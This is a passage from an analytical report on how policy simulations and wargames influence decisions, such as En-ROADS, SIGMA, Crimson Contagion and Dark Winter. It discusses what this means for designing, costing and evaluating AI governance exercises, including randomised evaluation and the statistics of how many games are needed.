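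The researchers also interviewed some participants, many of whom said they had taken or planned to take steps such as cutting their own emissions, moving investments towards clean energy, promoting a carbon price inside their company or electrifying its vehicles. But UMass Lowell groups completed actions with planned ones, and counts telling other people about En-ROADS as an action. The sessions also included people who already worked on sustainability, some of whom might have taken these steps anyway.

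Most of the researchers have links to the tool. Three of them work at MIT Sloan, and Andrew Jones is the executive director and co-founder of Climate Interactive. People with no stake in the tool's success should repeat the study, even though these researchers know En-ROADS very well and a journal published their paper.

Many of the same researchers had already studied a role-play version of En-ROADS. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) noted that little was known about whether people retain what they learn from such simulations or act on it. Climate Interactive says that a peer-reviewed study, apparently theirs, found that participants took climate actions afterwards and that the effects lasted for months.

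### What AI organisers can copy

The developers of En-ROADS test it against historical data and other climate models, so a leader who revises a belief about tree planting to match its results is probably closer to the truth. Nobody has a comparably tested model of how AI companies, governments and the technology affect one another, so when a simulation changes a minister's beliefs about AI, it is harder to tell whether the new beliefs are more accurate.

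Organisers could still copy the surveys and follow-up interviews. Conversations between participants may also have a similar effect in AI governance simulations, because they do not depend on an accurate model. A quarter of the interviewees in the En-ROADS study described their interactions with other participants as influential.

Counting the actions participants take afterwards would work less well for AI simulations than for the climate simulation En-ROADS, whose researchers broadly know which actions would reduce emissions. After an AI exercise, one minister might fund more safety testing, while another might rush to build a national AI model before a rival does. A simple count would treat these the same, so evaluators need to decide in advance which actions would count as an improvement.

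Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026), three of the developers of En-ROADS, hypothesise in *Designing for impact* that a rigorous and transparent model affects learning and action through the experience of a facilitated session, and they suggest this as a subject for future research. If they are right, an AI game based mostly on its designers' judgement may lead to less action than En-ROADS does. However, some games with doubtful assumptions have strongly affected their players, so rigour may matter more for whether players learn the right lesson than for whether they act on it.

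### SIGMA: a warning that reached the cabinet

The SIGMA games on Vietnam drew players as senior as any organiser of AI simulations could want. The first game of 1964 ran from 6 to 9 April with three teams of about 15 players, according to archivists' notes on the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*. The blog A Horse of Peas (2009) describes these players as working-level officials and officers from the CIA, the State Department and the military. The second game that year, SIGMA II-64, added top officials and generals, including national security adviser Bundy, CIA director McCone, deputy secretary of defense Cyrus Vance, General Curtis LeMay and General Earle Wheeler.

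*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes consistent results across the series, despite different players, scenarios and rules. The American team repeatedly tried and failed to bomb North Vietnam into giving up. The games suggested that the United States could not win by bombing alone, keep the war limited or control how it escalated. After the first game, in 1962, the team playing the communist side said it had aimed to win, even if that took years, while the Americans had seemed to aim only at not losing.

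Senior cabinet officials received reports on these findings, and the State Department and National Security Council used the results in their discussions. McCone and George Ball, the undersecretary of state, both recorded that the games had reduced their confidence in bombing. In 1964 Ball wrote to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, asking why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent game had shown that they would not work. Such a direct link between a game and an argument about a specific decision is rare. But Ball lost the argument, and sustained bombing of North Vietnam began in 1965.

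Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, to President Johnson. McNamara, Bundy and LeMay all attacked the games as useless and biased. One complaint was that the games gave too little weight to airpower, and McNamara thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. Two of the three had been among the most senior players in SIGMA II-64, but taking part did not make them accept the results.

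The critics had a point about the method. SIGMA I-64 used free adjudication, so a control group judged how well North Vietnam would withstand bombing. The bombing failed in the game partly because the control group ruled that it would, just as facilitators ruled on nationalisation in Intelligence Rising. Events later supported the control group, but in 1964 a general who believed in airpower could dismiss the result as the opinion of people who didn't. If the organisers had shown how much damage they expected from each raid and why it would not be enough, he would at least have had to argue with their reasons.

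H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told an audience at the Hoover Institution that the government had ignored the games' ominous conclusions. That may be true of Johnson, if he ever heard them, but it is unfair to Ball and McCone. We should also be careful about drawing a general lesson from SIGMA, because people remember it for a warning that came true, and nobody has counted the games from the same period whose warnings were wrong. A president who had acted on every alarming game might have made other mistakes.

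Secrecy does not fully explain why so little followed. Schneider and Ganz compare SIGMA with recent games about a war over Taiwan, which newspapers have covered and members of Congress have played. Those games indicated that the United States would run short of munitions, yet as of September 2024 it had not increased its stocks. Schneider and Ganz conclude that officials are likely to ignore, suppress or discredit games that conflict with what they already want to do. An AI exercise would probably meet the same resistance if its results implied that a government should slow down its own national champion.

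### Crimson Contagion: a warning with little time left

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held the main Crimson Contagion exercise from 13 to 16 August 2019. It simulated a new strain of bird flu spreading rapidly between people around the world. According to HuffPost, the outbreak in the scenario began in China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals took part, along with the White House National Security Council and many local health departments and companies.

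Many of the findings were specific enough to act on:

- HHS was supposed to lead the response, but it had no way to give tasks to other federal departments.
- It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies, and did not have it.
- The United States could not make enough masks, needles or vaccines, and other countries would be competing for the same imports.
- HHS and FEMA, the emergency management agency, both sent briefings to the White House, so participants were unsure which was the official one.

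Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, signed a memo summarising the findings on 9 December 2019. He asked the recipients to write solutions into their policies, plans and procedures. COVID-19 cases began to appear in the United States in late January 2020. *Biodefense* (2021), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, states that HHS officials said they had been too busy with the pandemic to address the findings. FEMA officials also said the pandemic had begun before they could put solutions in place.

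Lack of time excuses some of the failures. The exercise ended in August, and no department could have obtained $10 billion from Congress and built mask factories by January. But five months should have been enough to agree on who briefs the White House. That decision needed only two agencies and someone senior enough to settle it, not a new law.

The findings may never have reached the president or his closest advisers, even though National Security Council staff took part in the exercise. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* describes planning "many layers down in the bureaucracy", without enough attention from the top of the government or from Congress. HHS also restricted the after-action report to people who needed to know its contents and told them to lock it away when they weren't using it. The public could not read the full report until September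 2020, after a freedom of information request.

These problems were not new. GAO counted 74 biological exercises involving more than one federal agency between 2009 and 2019. Its auditors examined reports on 11 exercises and 8 real incidents from those years and found 155 areas for improvement that concerned several departments. Fifty-four involved coordinating the response and 52 involved managing information, and such problems kept appearing throughout the decade. Nobody routinely compared results across the government to find out why. The auditors did not check whether agencies had fixed individual problems, so agencies may have fixed some of them. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security claimed that preparedness had risen steadily since the 2009 flu pandemic.

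GAO made four recommendations to each of the four departments, 16 in total, including that they start monitoring exercise results together. It has since closed all 16 as "no longer valid", because a new biodefense strategy in 2022 abolished the committees that would have carried them out and did not transfer their duties to another body. AI policy recommendations are just as vulnerable to lapsing this way, without anyone rejecting them, because governments often reorganise the offices responsible.

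The Crimson Contagion exercise showed that the government's pandemic plan did not explain how the response should work when HHS was in charge. On 13 March 2020 the agencies issued an adapted plan that covered leadership by HHS and by FEMA. This is weak evidence that the exercise changed policy, because the agencies were by then facing the problem in a real pandemic and would probably have rewritten the plan without the exercise.

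A more encouraging account comes from two people who worked on New Mexico's response to COVID-19. In CNA's podcast *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, they discuss how lessons from Crimson Contagion shaped that response. This is their own recollection, but a state health department could plausibly change its procedures faster than the federal government could change its laws.

### Persuasion "for good or ill"

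Organisers want senior officials to play in person because reports often fail to persuade people. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, argue that games get their power from experience. The designers supply only part of the story, and players create the rest through what they say and do, whereas readers follow a story that somebody else wrote.

Perla and McGrady's explanation draws on research about fiction. When people read a story, they seem to believe it for a moment before a slower process sorts fact from invention. How hard they work at this depends on whether they could act on the information. Players in a game have to act, and they have to think as if the situation were real to play their roles. They also feel responsible for what follows. Perla and McGrady therefore expect players to remember a game for longer than a book or film, and to let it affect how they behave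 in later crises.

The argument fits what many players report, but there is little evidence for it. In one experiment that Perla and McGrady cite, students read a passage that created some suspense about whether George Washington would become the first American president. They then took longer to confirm that he had. Perla and McGrady admit that this "doesn't prove much", and the students were reading rather than playing a game.

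Perla and McGrady also describe a case in which a game may have helped to change a budget. In 1998 President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts whether it was credible. At about the same time, in March, the White House held a wargame on the subject. Clinton called a special cabinet meeting on 10 April and then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. Nobody can separate the game's effect from the novel's, but according to an account that Perla and McGrady cite, the novel had affected Clinton more than anything he had learned from official sources.

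Perla and McGrady think games can persuade people "for good or ill", and their main example of the danger is Dark Winter, a two-day game in June 2001 about a smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and other players had been governors or senior health and security officials. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high. Starting from a single case, the third round of infections would have 1,000 new cases under that assumption, but only 27 if each person infected three others.

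The players faced an almost unstoppable epidemic. Nunn later told Congress about "simulated shock, stress, and horror" and testified that the country was unprepared. His conviction came partly from an assumption he had no reason to question during play, though he may have been right. The designers knew that too low a number could also mislead people. Perla and McGrady add that organisers reused some of Dark Winter's assumptions in exercises on other diseases.

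An AI simulation could mislead a minister in the same way if its designers overestimated how quickly a rogue AI agent can copy itself. It could also mislead her by chance, even with perfect rules. Suppose an AI crisis ends in war in one game out of ten. If ten ministers each play once, in separate games, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will see a war (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That minister will remember making the decisions that led to it, and the nine-in-ten chance of a different ending may seem abstract by comparison. If she controls the defence budget, her one game could affect policy more than all the others.

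Organisers can also make a game too comfortable. Perla and McGrady call this the "sanitary fantasy", in which nothing embarrassing happens and nobody on the players' side misbehaves. They doubt that a game about the Iraq war could have been realistic without something like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which most designers would not have imagined or wanted to include. In an AI game, the equivalent might be a safety institute that hides a failed test, or a minister who owns shares in the AI company involved.

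Perla and McGrady recommend that decision-makers combine role-play with board games, which let players see and change the rules that turn decisions into results, and with computer games, which people can repeat many times. An organiser with only an afternoon could instead have the facilitator show a minister, before she leaves, how other groups' games ended and which assumption would have changed her own result most.

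### How to measure whether a simulation changes anything

When more agencies want to play than the available sessions can hold, organisers can use the waiting list to run an experiment. Suppose 40 government agencies in several countries want to play an AI crisis exercise. The organisers draw lots to decide which 20 play this month and which 20 play in six months. Just before the second group plays, an independent evaluator checks what both groups have done.

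The waiting agencies also volunteered, and their officials read the same news. If AI agents attack another company during those six months, both groups will have a reason to improve their plans, and only the difference between the groups will count as an effect of the exercise. The lottery should assign whole agencies rather than individual officials, because colleagues will tell each other what happened in the game.

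The evaluator should rely more on what agencies do than on what officials remember. One simple measure is whether each agency has named a person, and a deputy, who can order an AI system to be disconnected. The evaluator could also phone the duty desk with a fictional incident and time how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision. Written plans are useful if they are specific. For *Supporting general practices to develop green action plans to reduce carbon emissions*, researchers ran workshops where staff at doctors' surgeries wrote plans for the next 12 months. Every action had a leader, an intended result and a timescale, so anyone could check the plans a year later.

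With forty agencies, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. If 20% of the waiting agencies and 60% of those that had played named someone, a standard test would detect the difference roughly three times in four. If the exercise raised the share only to 40%, the test would detect the difference a little over a quarter of the time.

Cancellations make this worse. The evaluator has to compare all the agencies, including those that dropped out, by the date the lottery gave them, because agencies that attend may be better organised to begin with. If the exercise raises the share by 40 points but only half the first group attends, the difference between the groups will be about 20 points. Dividing 20 by the attendance rate of 0.5 recovers the 40 if an invitation alone has no effect, but the estimate will be much less precise. Getting a firm commitment from every agency before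 drawing lots would help.

The comparison also ends when the second group plays. Six months is enough time to name a duty officer or rewrite a procedure, but not to pass a law. To measure slower changes, the organisers would have to make the second group wait longer, and some agencies might then drop out or arrange their own exercise.

There are too few leading AI companies for this design, but a single company could randomly choose which of its own problems an exercise covers. Its security team might list 20 known gaps in the company's response plan and draw ten at random for the exercise. Six months later, someone who does not know which ten were drawn would check which of the 20 gaps the company had closed. If it had closed eight of the ten gaps in the exercise and three of the others, the exercise probably helped, although it may have drawn effort away from the gaps it left out. Several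 companies could pool their totals without revealing what the gaps were.

An evaluator cannot run a randomised trial on a single prime minister or chief executive. The best alternative is to compare her stated plans before the game with notes of what she decided during it and dated drafts of any policy that followed. The evaluator should also ask her staff what else that month, including anything she read, could have influenced her.

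## What does each choice of players cost, and how can groups be combined?

A trial with 40 agencies would need 40 sessions. That would take 80 hours of play if each session lasted two hours, as in RAND's exercises, or more than 180 hours if each lasted as long as the average Intelligence Rising game. The organisers' own work takes much longer, and most of it comes before play begins.

### Hours of play

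The 43 Intelligence Rising games took almost 200 hours in all, or about 4.6 hours each. With ten players, a typical number, an average game therefore uses about 46 hours of their combined time. The seven societal-conflict games that Arnold and colleagues describe lasted two hours each, so a session with 13 players would use only 26 hours.

Players also get less from the shorter format. RAND's players advise one government on two scripted events, so they never see a treaty they signed fail three rounds later. A trainee who wants to understand why agreements fail probably needs that experience, but a minister deciding who should be able to shut down an AI model may not.

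Volunteers can run long games with very few staff. A community space organised Ω Labs' *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* for its own circle. The game lasts three to four hours, with turns of about 30 minutes, and one facilitator plays the rest of the world. The player-made version of Intelligence Rising described in the forum post *agi development role playing game* can take up to 20 players with the same small team of organisers.

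Global 21, the largest wargame in the history of the US Naval War College, is at the other extreme. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report that more than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, which would total 126,000 person-hours if everyone had attended throughout. The college used computer models to help decide the results of the fighting, and needed more computers, specialists and space to run them.

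Compton and colleagues warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may be tempted to fit the turns around the model. In an exercise for a minister, one run would take half the session.

### Preparation and money

*Strategic Wargaming Series Handbook* (Markley, 2015) describes how the US Army War College prepares its games, starting about 100 days ahead. The project manager needs an analyst, facilitators or umpires, note-takers, a scenario developer, a report writer and people to manage rooms and equipment, although one person can fill several roles. The team rehearses three to five working days before play. The college ran seven or eight games a year with a permanent wargaming division.

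Organisers of AI simulations rarely publish their costs, but Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that runs Intelligence Rising, has to file accounts. Its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024) covers the 18 months to April 2024, when the charity spent £192,548. About £150,000 of this went to a documentary film. The charity ran about 20 games in that time, so the remaining £42,500 or so works out at around £2,100 per game. It estimates that about 150 people took part, assuming eight players per game, which works out at around £280 per player.

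The true cost was probably higher, because some facilitators were volunteers and researchers had designed the game before the charity existed. But the £42,500 also paid for branding and new materials, which the charity can reuse. Its charitable activities, which included games for paying clients, brought in £8,745, about a fifth of the £42,500, so donors covered most of the cost. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TECHNOLOGY STRATEGY ROLEPLAY* gives total spending of £220,110 for the following year, but does not show how much of this was spent on games.

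Commercial games can cost several times more. Cranfield University's *Will your organisation survive the future?* advertises an uncustomised futures game from £12,000 for non-profit and educational organisations. This is a different product from Intelligence Rising, and its price has to cover things that volunteers and donors provide for Intelligence Rising. Still, a £2,000 budget may be far too small for a professionally run game.

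### What changes with the players

No published accounts break costs down by type of player, so the entries in this table are judgements based on how the exercises work.

| | Students and trainees | Practitioners | Senior decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | One teacher can supply a whole group | Each employer has to release its staff | Personal approaches, often through their offices |
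| Session length | Half a day, or several classes | Half a day, sometimes longer | About two hours |
| Main preparation | Explaining what institutions can do | Getting procedures and technical details right | Checking legal powers and writing a short briefing |
| Chance of repeat play | High | Moderate, if exercises are part of the job | Low |
| Cost of a failed session | Another class next week | Lost working hours and a reluctant employer | Perhaps the only opportunity |

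Students' timetables make it easy to spread a game over several sessions, but few ministers could commit to that. Technology Strategy Roleplay once ran Intelligence Rising over three sessions with an academic partner, followed by a seminar. This format lets players look things up between sessions or reconsider a bad decision.

Cancellations are especially disruptive when a scenario depends on particular people. If an exercise needs three ministers and each independently has an 80% chance of attending, all three will attend only 51% of the time (0.8³). But a real crisis may keep all of them away at once. Organisers can reduce the risk by writing a scenario that works with any one of the ministers and having deputies ready for the other roles.

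The Army War College avoids part of the recruitment problem because its students are experienced officers, and up to 80 senior officers from foreign armed forces join them each year. Markley says the wargaming team draws on both groups and adds outside experts when needed. These players know how institutions work, yet they are almost as easy to gather as other students. An organiser of AI simulations could look for similar players on training courses for civil servants, police commanders or hospital managers. They would be only slightly harder to recruit than undergraduates and would notice many more mistakes.

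### How much can a number of games show?

Cheap players make it possible to run many games, which matters most when an organiser wants to know how often something happens. If an outcome has probability *p* in each game, the chance that it never appears in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives an upper limit for the true frequency:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Games in which the outcome never appeared | Its true frequency could still be about |
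|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 26 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |

Shamir and colleagues report that six issues dominated discussion in all three of their European sessions. By the same calculation, an issue that comes up in three out of three sessions could have a true frequency as low as 37% (0.05^(1/3)). Governments could reasonably prepare for these six issues, but a fourth group might easily have talked about something else.

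To bring the upper limit down to 1%, an organiser would need 299 games without the outcome. At two hours each, with 13 players, those games would take about 600 hours and nearly 3,900 seats. A university could fill that many seats over several years, but no country has enough ministers to do so.

The formula assumes that every game has the same design and that the games' results are independent. Real series do not meet these conditions. RAND's 26 games covered five scenarios, an average of about five games each. If an outcome could occur in only one of those scenarios and did not occur in five games of it, the upper limit would be 45% instead of 11%.

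Intelligence Rising has a different problem, because the same three facilitators ran every game. If an outcome depends entirely on how a facilitator rules, the 43 games contain only three independent observations, and the limit goes back up to 63%. The right limit is presumably between 7% and 63%, depending on the outcome. Some records are also missing, so for an event that only the record forms would reveal, just 17 games can be counted and the limit is 16%.

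Some games also never give players the chance to take the action being studied. For example, only games in which an Intelligence Rising team had a transformative system ready can show whether teams would delay one, so only those should count towards *n*. If researchers choose an outcome after the games because it never happened, the calculation exaggerates what they know, since any series of games will lack some fairly common events by chance.

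Even a perfect series of games describes only the kind of people who played. Researchers could use forty-three games with students to bound how often students make a given choice, but not to tell whether officials would choose the same way.

An organiser who only wants to discover a problem needs far fewer games. If one session suggests that nobody in the government has the power to order a shutdown, a lawyer can check whether this is true without the organiser having to run the game with another 42 groups.

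### Testing a design with students first

Suppose an unclear instruction confuses half of all groups. Three student sessions would have an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of revealing the problem and would take three classroom afternoons. If a minister's group played first, there would be a 50% chance that she spent some of her two hours working out what the instruction meant.

These tests need to happen weeks before the main session. In the War College's process, the designers have settled the structure, scenario and list of players by the time they rehearse. If a team discovers three days before the session that its second turn makes no sense, it has time for small fixes, such as correcting a handout, but hardly enough time to write a new turn.

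Test sessions also give new facilitators practice. By April 2024, at least eight people were available to run Intelligence Rising, four of them still in training. By then, Technology Strategy Roleplay had also held practice games in which new facilitators tried out versions in other languages. Facilitators who have handled unexpected moves by students, such as an attempt to buy every computer chip in Taiwan, will be calmer when a general does the same.

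Students are less likely than officials to notice that a decision in the script would never reach a real minister, or that the minister would already have settled it with a phone call. An official therefore still needs to read the script. If the organisers want to compare later groups, they should stop changing the script once testing ends. They should also ask the students not to publish the twist.

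### Letting practitioners rehearse before their leaders join

In a staged exercise, practitioners first work through the incident without their leaders. They can fix some problems themselves, so the leaders only need to deal with those that require their authority. For example, a company's security team might find that disconnecting a rogue AI agent takes 40 minutes and would also cut off a hospital that uses the same service. The team can speed up the disconnection, but the chief executive has to decide whether to cut off the hospital.

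The SIGMA games of 1964, with their separate working group and cabinet, used a version of this. Global 21 divided the work differently. The game was mainly about the decisions of senior commanders, but its models needed precise details, such as the speed and course of ships. A few players therefore served as "Battle Watch" officers, who set these details within the commanders' orders.

An AI exercise could do the same by having engineers carry out a minister's decision to isolate a data centre while she deals with the political consequences, but the organisers would have to record who decided what. Otherwise, they might report an engineer's clever technical response as the minister's, or blame her for a mistake she never heard about. Compton and colleagues needed several analysts to separate the Battle Watch's decisions from those of the commanders and their staffs.

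The main danger of staging is that practitioners will hand their leaders a finished answer. The chief executive may then approve it in five minutes, and nobody learns how she would weigh the hospital against the rest of the company. To guard against this, the facilitator can ask the first group for two options and its main disagreement, and keep back an inject that neither group has seen. Practitioners may also hide the most embarrassing problems before the chief executive arrives, so the facilitator, rather than the head of security, should report which faults came up in the first session.

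This sequence saves time for leaders but not for practitioners, who have to attend twice. It makes most sense when the practitioners would learn something useful even if the leaders cancelled.

### Seating different ranks together

Players in a mixed group can catch a misunderstanding immediately. If a minister says she will switch off the model within the hour, an engineer can tell her that it runs in nine countries. In a staged exercise, that correction might come only after she had built her whole plan on the mistake. Markley writes that most players at the War College, where officers on the course sit beside outside experts, find the exchange of ideas rewarding. That is an organiser's impression, though, and people can enjoy a discussion even when only two of them really speak.

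Rank can affect whose view a group accepts, even on questions of fact. In the 1950s, the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave problems to American bomber crews, each with a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. The crews were less likely to accept a correct answer from the gunner, who had the least authority, than from the pilot. The crews had a military chain of command, so the effect may be weaker among people from different organisations who have just met, but a minister, her adviser and an engineer from her own department also have a chain of command.

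There is less evidence from governance games. Downes-Martin's story of the retired officer who redesigned a game shows how much influence a senior player can have, but not how often rank changes a decision.

An organiser could measure the influence of rank with little extra work. Before discussion starts, each player privately writes down a recommendation, which the organiser later compares with the group's final choice. If groups usually choose what their most senior member first recommended, rank may be the reason, but senior people may also know more. To separate the two, the organiser can give one important fact, such as the number of countries in which the model runs, to a single player in each group. The most senior player receives it in half of the groups, chosen at random, and the most junior player receives it in the rest. If groups use the fact less often when the junior player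 has it, a difference in knowledge cannot be the reason.

The private recommendations are useful even without an experiment because they preserve ideas that never reach the discussion, and the facilitator can read them out without names. Asking the most junior person to speak first may also help, although she will still know that her boss will speak next.

Sessions that mix ranks seem best suited to problems where people at each rank know part of the answer. They are a poor way to find out whether staff follow a procedure, because an engineer who routinely skips a step is unlikely to skip it in front of a minister.

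### One budget, three aims

Suppose an organiser in a government department has £30,000 (all figures in this example are invented). Writing a scenario costs £12,000. The remaining £18,000 would pay for 18 sessions with students or trainees at £1,000 each, six with practitioners at £3,000 each, or two with a minister at £9,000 each.

| Aim | Student or trainee sessions | Practitioner sessions | Ministerial sessions | Other spending |
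|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train 60 new policy staff | 12 | 1 | 0 | £3,000 on a follow-up test |
| Test an incident procedure | 3 | 5 | 0 | None |
| Inform a minister | 3 | 2 | 1 | None |

To train the new staff, the organiser puts them in groups of ten and lets everyone play twice. Experienced officials play first and correct anything in the scenario that would mislead the recruits about how the department works. Three months later, the organiser tests what the recruits remember. The programme costs £500 per recruit.

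This plan assumes that the department needs its own scenario. If players would learn the same things from an existing game, the organiser could save the £12,000. Twelve sessions at £2,100 each, roughly what Intelligence Rising cost its charity per game, would come to £25,200. At Cranfield's starting price, however, the whole budget would pay for only two sessions, so writing a new scenario would be much better value.

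For the incident procedure, the organiser wants to find a hidden fault, such as a duty officer who lacks the password to disconnect a system. Suppose each practitioner session has a 40% chance of exposing the fault and each student session has a 5% chance. Six practitioner sessions would have a 95% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.6⁶), compared with 60% for 18 student sessions (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The plan in the table replaces one practitioner session with three student sessions, which lowers the chance from 95% to 93% but lets students find confusing instructions before the real test.

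Students would be better value than practitioners if they had more than about a 16% chance of finding the fault in each session, because the same budget would pay for three times as many sessions. They might have that chance with a contradiction in the written procedure, which any careful reader could spot, but it seems unlikely with a missing password. The calculation also assumes that different practitioners play each time. If the department has only two duty teams, the organiser should test each team once and spend the rest of the budget on checking that they have fixed what they found.

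An organiser who wants to inform a minister can run the exercise in three stages. Students first test the script, officials then work out which questions they can settle without the minister, and she plays once, for two hours. If she cancels, her officials can still brief her on what they found.

The alternative is to skip the preparation and book the minister twice, in case she cancels. If she has a 30% chance of cancelling each time, the chance that she plays at least once is 91% (1 − 0.3²), compared with 70% for a single booking. If a cancelled session loses the full £9,000 and a second game would teach her nothing new, the staged plan is better only if the preparation makes her session at least 30% more useful (0.91 ÷ 0.70 = 1.3). With a 10% chance of cancelling, the session would need to be only 10% more useful. These thresholds exclude anything the officials learn, and that learning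 is a further reason to stage the exercise. But if the minister is very likely to cancel and her officials already know the subject well, the organiser should book two dates.
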